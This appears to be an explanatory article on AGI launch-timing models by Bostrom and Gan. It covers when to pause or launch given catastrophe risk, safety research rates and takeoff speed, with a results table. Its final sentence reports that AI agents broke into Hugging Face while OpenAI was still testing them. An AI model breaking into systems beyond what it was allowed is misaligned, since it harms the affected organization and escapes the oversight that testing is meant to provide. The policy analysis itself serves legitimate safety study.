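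Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a threshold of about 19 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, people should wait about nine years. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, they should wait less than two years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little.

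A more detailed version allows safety work to speed up once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. In one of the paper's scenarios, the risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI is available. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that and 2 percent from then on. The table gives Bostrom's results for this scenario, in which AGI would normally arrive in five years.

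| Initial risk of catastrophe | Best pause once AGI is available | Best launch date if developers can also reach AGI sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 5 years before AGI would normally arrive |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.7 years before |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.7 years before |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 3.7 years before |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years after |
| 95% | 5 years | 5 years after |

In the model, the best policy at moderate risks is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for up to about a year to benefit from rapid safety gains. At high risks, it is better to approach AGI without hurrying and pause for longer. Bostrom finds that making the launch date depend on safety test results leads to an earlier launch when systems keep passing and a later one when they keep failing.

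By Bostrom's rates, late time also varies in value. In the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, safety work reduces risk about 23 times faster than it did before. In the following year it is between five and six times faster, and then the advantage disappears. If time during takeoff followed the same pattern, shortening takeoff from two years to one would lose as much safety progress as 2.4 early years provide, so a pause that added five early years would be worthwhile. Shortening it to three months would lose as much as 7.5 early years provide, and the same pause would do harm. A fast takeoff is worst when it leaves researchers too little time to do even the easiest work on the new system.

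The rates are assumed rather than measured. The models also contain no overhang, since they assume people can simply choose the launch date. His case for moving quickly is based on deaths during the wait and the safety gains he expects once AGI exists.

The answer also depends heavily on counting only people alive today. Bostrom told a reader he would not argue that this is the correct stance. If future generations count too, ordinary deaths matter much less than anything that could end humanity. If other dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year until a successful AI launch removed them, maximizing humanity's chance of survival would mean waiting until the risk from AI was below 1 percent. If that risk started at 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the wait would be about 38 years instead of nine.

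In Gan's model, a late pause can be worse than an early one. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent in an 18-month takeoff at full speed, and at about 40 percent under strict safety rules. Gan represents those rules as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and sets the productivity of safety research so that the result is 40 percent, which means the model assumes the improvement. Applying his formulas to the same pause halfway up the capability scale gives a 67 percent chance of catastrophe. By then, people have already faced a quarter of the danger, and the AI model they live with during the pause is much more dangerous. Safety research would have to be about four times as productive during the late pause to match the early one.

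Bostrom's late pause avoids most of that drawback because it happens before developers deploy the AGI, and his model includes the danger from AI only at launch. His advice is therefore safer to follow if developers can study a powerful system without letting it cause harm. But the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them.
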